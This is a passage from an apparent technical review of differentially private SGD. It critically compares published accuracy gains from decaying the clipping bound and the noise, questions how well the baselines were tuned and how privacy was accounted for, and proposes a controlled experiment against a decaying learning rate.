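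| | Lower C only | 66.93 | 68.37 | 72.02 | 77.65 |
| | Lower both | 71.87 | 72.14 | 75.06 | 79.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | Constant C and σ | 45.37 | 58.63 | 74.65 | 80.81 |
| | Lower C only | 82.93 | 83.65 | 84.06 | 84.98 |
| | Lower both | 84.88 | 85.36 | 86.21 | 87.89 |

Here too, the gains shrink as ε grows. On CIFAR-10, the gain from lowering both the clipping bound and the noise falls from 25.5 to 8.8 points. But the accuracies are hard to reconcile with other work. Zhu and colleagues report 72% at ε = 0.3, and even their constant-noise baseline exceeds 56% at ε = 1. Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced De and colleagues' self-augmentation method in an easier setting, with all of CIFAR-10 in one place, and got 49% at ε = 0.5 and 56% at ε = 1.

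The amount of noise makes these figures more puzzling. Each simulated computer held 2,500 images. At ε = 0.3 and δ = 10⁻⁴, Zhu and colleagues' formula for converting a privacy budget gives a μ_tot of about 0.108. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and the training curves cover about 3,500 steps. With constant σ, their composition formula then implies that the noise averaged over all 20 computers was at least 160 times as long as C at every step, however many images each computer drew. In the running example with 10,000 parameters, the noise was about as long as C. Lowering C shrinks the noise and the longest gradient that clipping allows by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 160 or more.

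ResNet-18 reached 67% accuracy in the runs that lowered only C, which is hard to explain under those conditions. The experiments may have differed from the written description in a way that affects the privacy guarantee. Until another group reproduces these results, they are weak evidence of how much a schedule helps.

### Did the constant settings get a fair chance?

A schedule can outperform a fixed bound because it changes C during training or because its designers searched harder for good settings. Wei and Liu tried the same six starting bounds with and without decay. Their comparison is the most even of the three, and it showed the smallest gains.

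Du and colleagues do not describe a search for the best constant bound. On MNIST, their schedules started at C = 1.5, and the constant-noise run may have used 1.5 throughout. They searched 64 combinations of decay rates for the schedules. A tenfold exponential decay from 1.5 ends at 0.15 and averages about 0.59 over the run. To test whether the decline itself helped, they would also have needed to try constant bounds of 0.59 and 0.15.

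Zhu and colleagues tried only five constant bounds, compared with 64 combinations for the full schedule. The lowest constant bound they tried for ResNet-18 was 1, while the steepest schedule ended at 0.7. For the smaller network, the lowest constant bound was 0.5 and the steepest schedule ended at 0.4. If the best constant bound was lower than any they tried, part of the schedule's advantage came from using lower bounds than the constant runs did.

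A bigger search also inflates the best score by luck. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network with 500 random seeds and measured how much accuracy varied. At ε = 1, the standard deviation was 0.20 points on MNIST and 0.81 on CIFAR-10. If a researcher ran 64 equally good settings five times each and reported the highest average, it would exceed the true accuracy by about 0.2 points on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Picking the best of five constant bounds would add only half as much. This effect is too small to explain Du and colleagues' gain of 3.17 points on MNIST, but it could account for part of some smaller gains.

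Du and colleagues averaged their MNIST results over five runs, and Zhu and colleagues did the same for all their results. Wei and Liu, who report a 0.2-point gain on CIFAR-10, don't say how many runs they made. Bao and Bindschaedler's rule of thumb is that a reliable comparison needs 16 runs divided by the square of the gain, with the gain measured in standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.81 points, confirming a 0.2-point gain would take about 260 runs of each method.

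None of the three papers counted tuning toward the privacy budget, although under zCDP a search over 64 schedules would use almost 13 times as much of the budget as a search over five constant bounds. Trainers could avoid this privacy loss by choosing the schedule on public data, if it also works on the private data. Du and colleagues found that a wide range of decay rates improved on constant settings, so a trainer might not need to search at all, but they used the same constant baseline.

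The choice of accountant can affect accuracy more than the choice of schedule. Du and colleagues also ran two earlier methods that lower σ during training but count the privacy loss more loosely, and so need more noise for the same ε. On MNIST at ε = 1.2, these methods reached 65.33% and 92.60% accuracy, compared with 95.50% for constant settings with the tighter accounting. A comparison between schedules and constant settings is informative only if both use the same accountant. Even then, Du and colleagues' central limit approximation can understate ε, which may slightly favor schedules that lower σ. Schedules that lower only C don't get this advantage, because σ is the same at every step.

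The learning rate got the least attention. Zhu and colleagues used one constant rate per task, and Du and colleagues used 0.15 on MNIST for both constant and changing bounds. Lowering the clipping bound C also shortens the updates whenever gradients are longer than C, so the runs with a changing bound may have had an effectively falling learning rate while the constant runs did not.

The DC-SGD experiments suggest that decaying C gains little over a more carefully tuned constant bound. In those experiments, Du and colleagues' decay schedule raised accuracy by at most one point.

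### What replication of other methods suggests

Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 recent methods for private training whose inventors had claimed record accuracy. Under the original conditions, their results were consistent with the claims for all 11. When they changed the dataset or the model, only seven methods fully delivered the reported improvements. The weaker papers tended to test few tasks, report a single run, or leave out the experiments that would separate the effect of one change from another.

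None of the 11 methods Bao and Bindschaedler tested lowers C during training or adapts it to the gradients, although their survey includes Du and colleagues' method and several others with a changing bound. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute the gains from schedules.

Automatic clipping, which removes the need to choose the clipping bound C, reached 98.14% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.15% for ordinary clipping. On Fashion-MNIST, automatic clipping reached 86.72% and ordinary clipping 86.65%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Defenders of a small constant bound would expect this result, but the test was about convenience, and both methods kept their settings constant.

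A gain can depend on a weak baseline, as one of their results shows. Adding an extra normalization layer called ScaleNorm raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.68% to 72.71%. Reordering the network's layers instead raised it to 74.07%, but adding ScaleNorm to the reordered network lowered it to 72.95%. A schedule might similarly lose its advantage once a trainer adopts large batches, self-augmentation and the other methods that improved private training after 2021.

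However, some of those methods help least under strict privacy budgets, where schedules seem to help most. Self-augmentation added 6.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, 3.3 at ε = 1 and only 0.2 at ε = 0.1. A gain of a point or two from a schedule would be worth more under a strict budget because there are fewer good alternatives.

### The missing experiment

None of these papers compares a decaying bound with a decaying learning rate, with both fully tuned and ε equal. Such an experiment would separate the critics' explanation from the simpler one that training needs smaller steps towards the end. It needs four versions of the same run:

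| | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant C | Standard baseline | Smaller steps late in training |
| Decaying C | The schedules tested so far | Both changes |

All four versions would use the same σ, q and T, which guarantees exactly equal privacy. Each version would get the same number of trial settings, and the constant bounds tried would have to include values as low as 0.1. The researcher would choose settings on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another part with new random seeds, so that a lucky trial couldn't determine the result.

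With plain DP-SGD, the two explanations predict different outcomes. If nearly every gradient stays longer than C, lowering C has the same effect as lowering the learning rate by the same factor, so the version that lowers only C and the version that lowers only the learning rate should perform equally well. If most gradients become much shorter than C, lowering C should work better because it reduces the noise without slowing progress. Recording the ratio of each gradient's norm to C would show which case applied.

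The well-tuned constant bound might also match or beat everything else. Most gradients would then probably be longer than the bound for the whole run, so there would be little surplus noise for a schedule to remove. Repeating the experiment with Adam would help distinguish these cases, since Adam cancels most of the effect of a slowly falling C on long gradients but not on short ones.

The experiment is feasible on small datasets. Given the variation that Bao and Bindschaedler measured on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, their rule of thumb requires about ten or eleven final runs of each version to detect a difference of one point, and about 42 to detect half a point.
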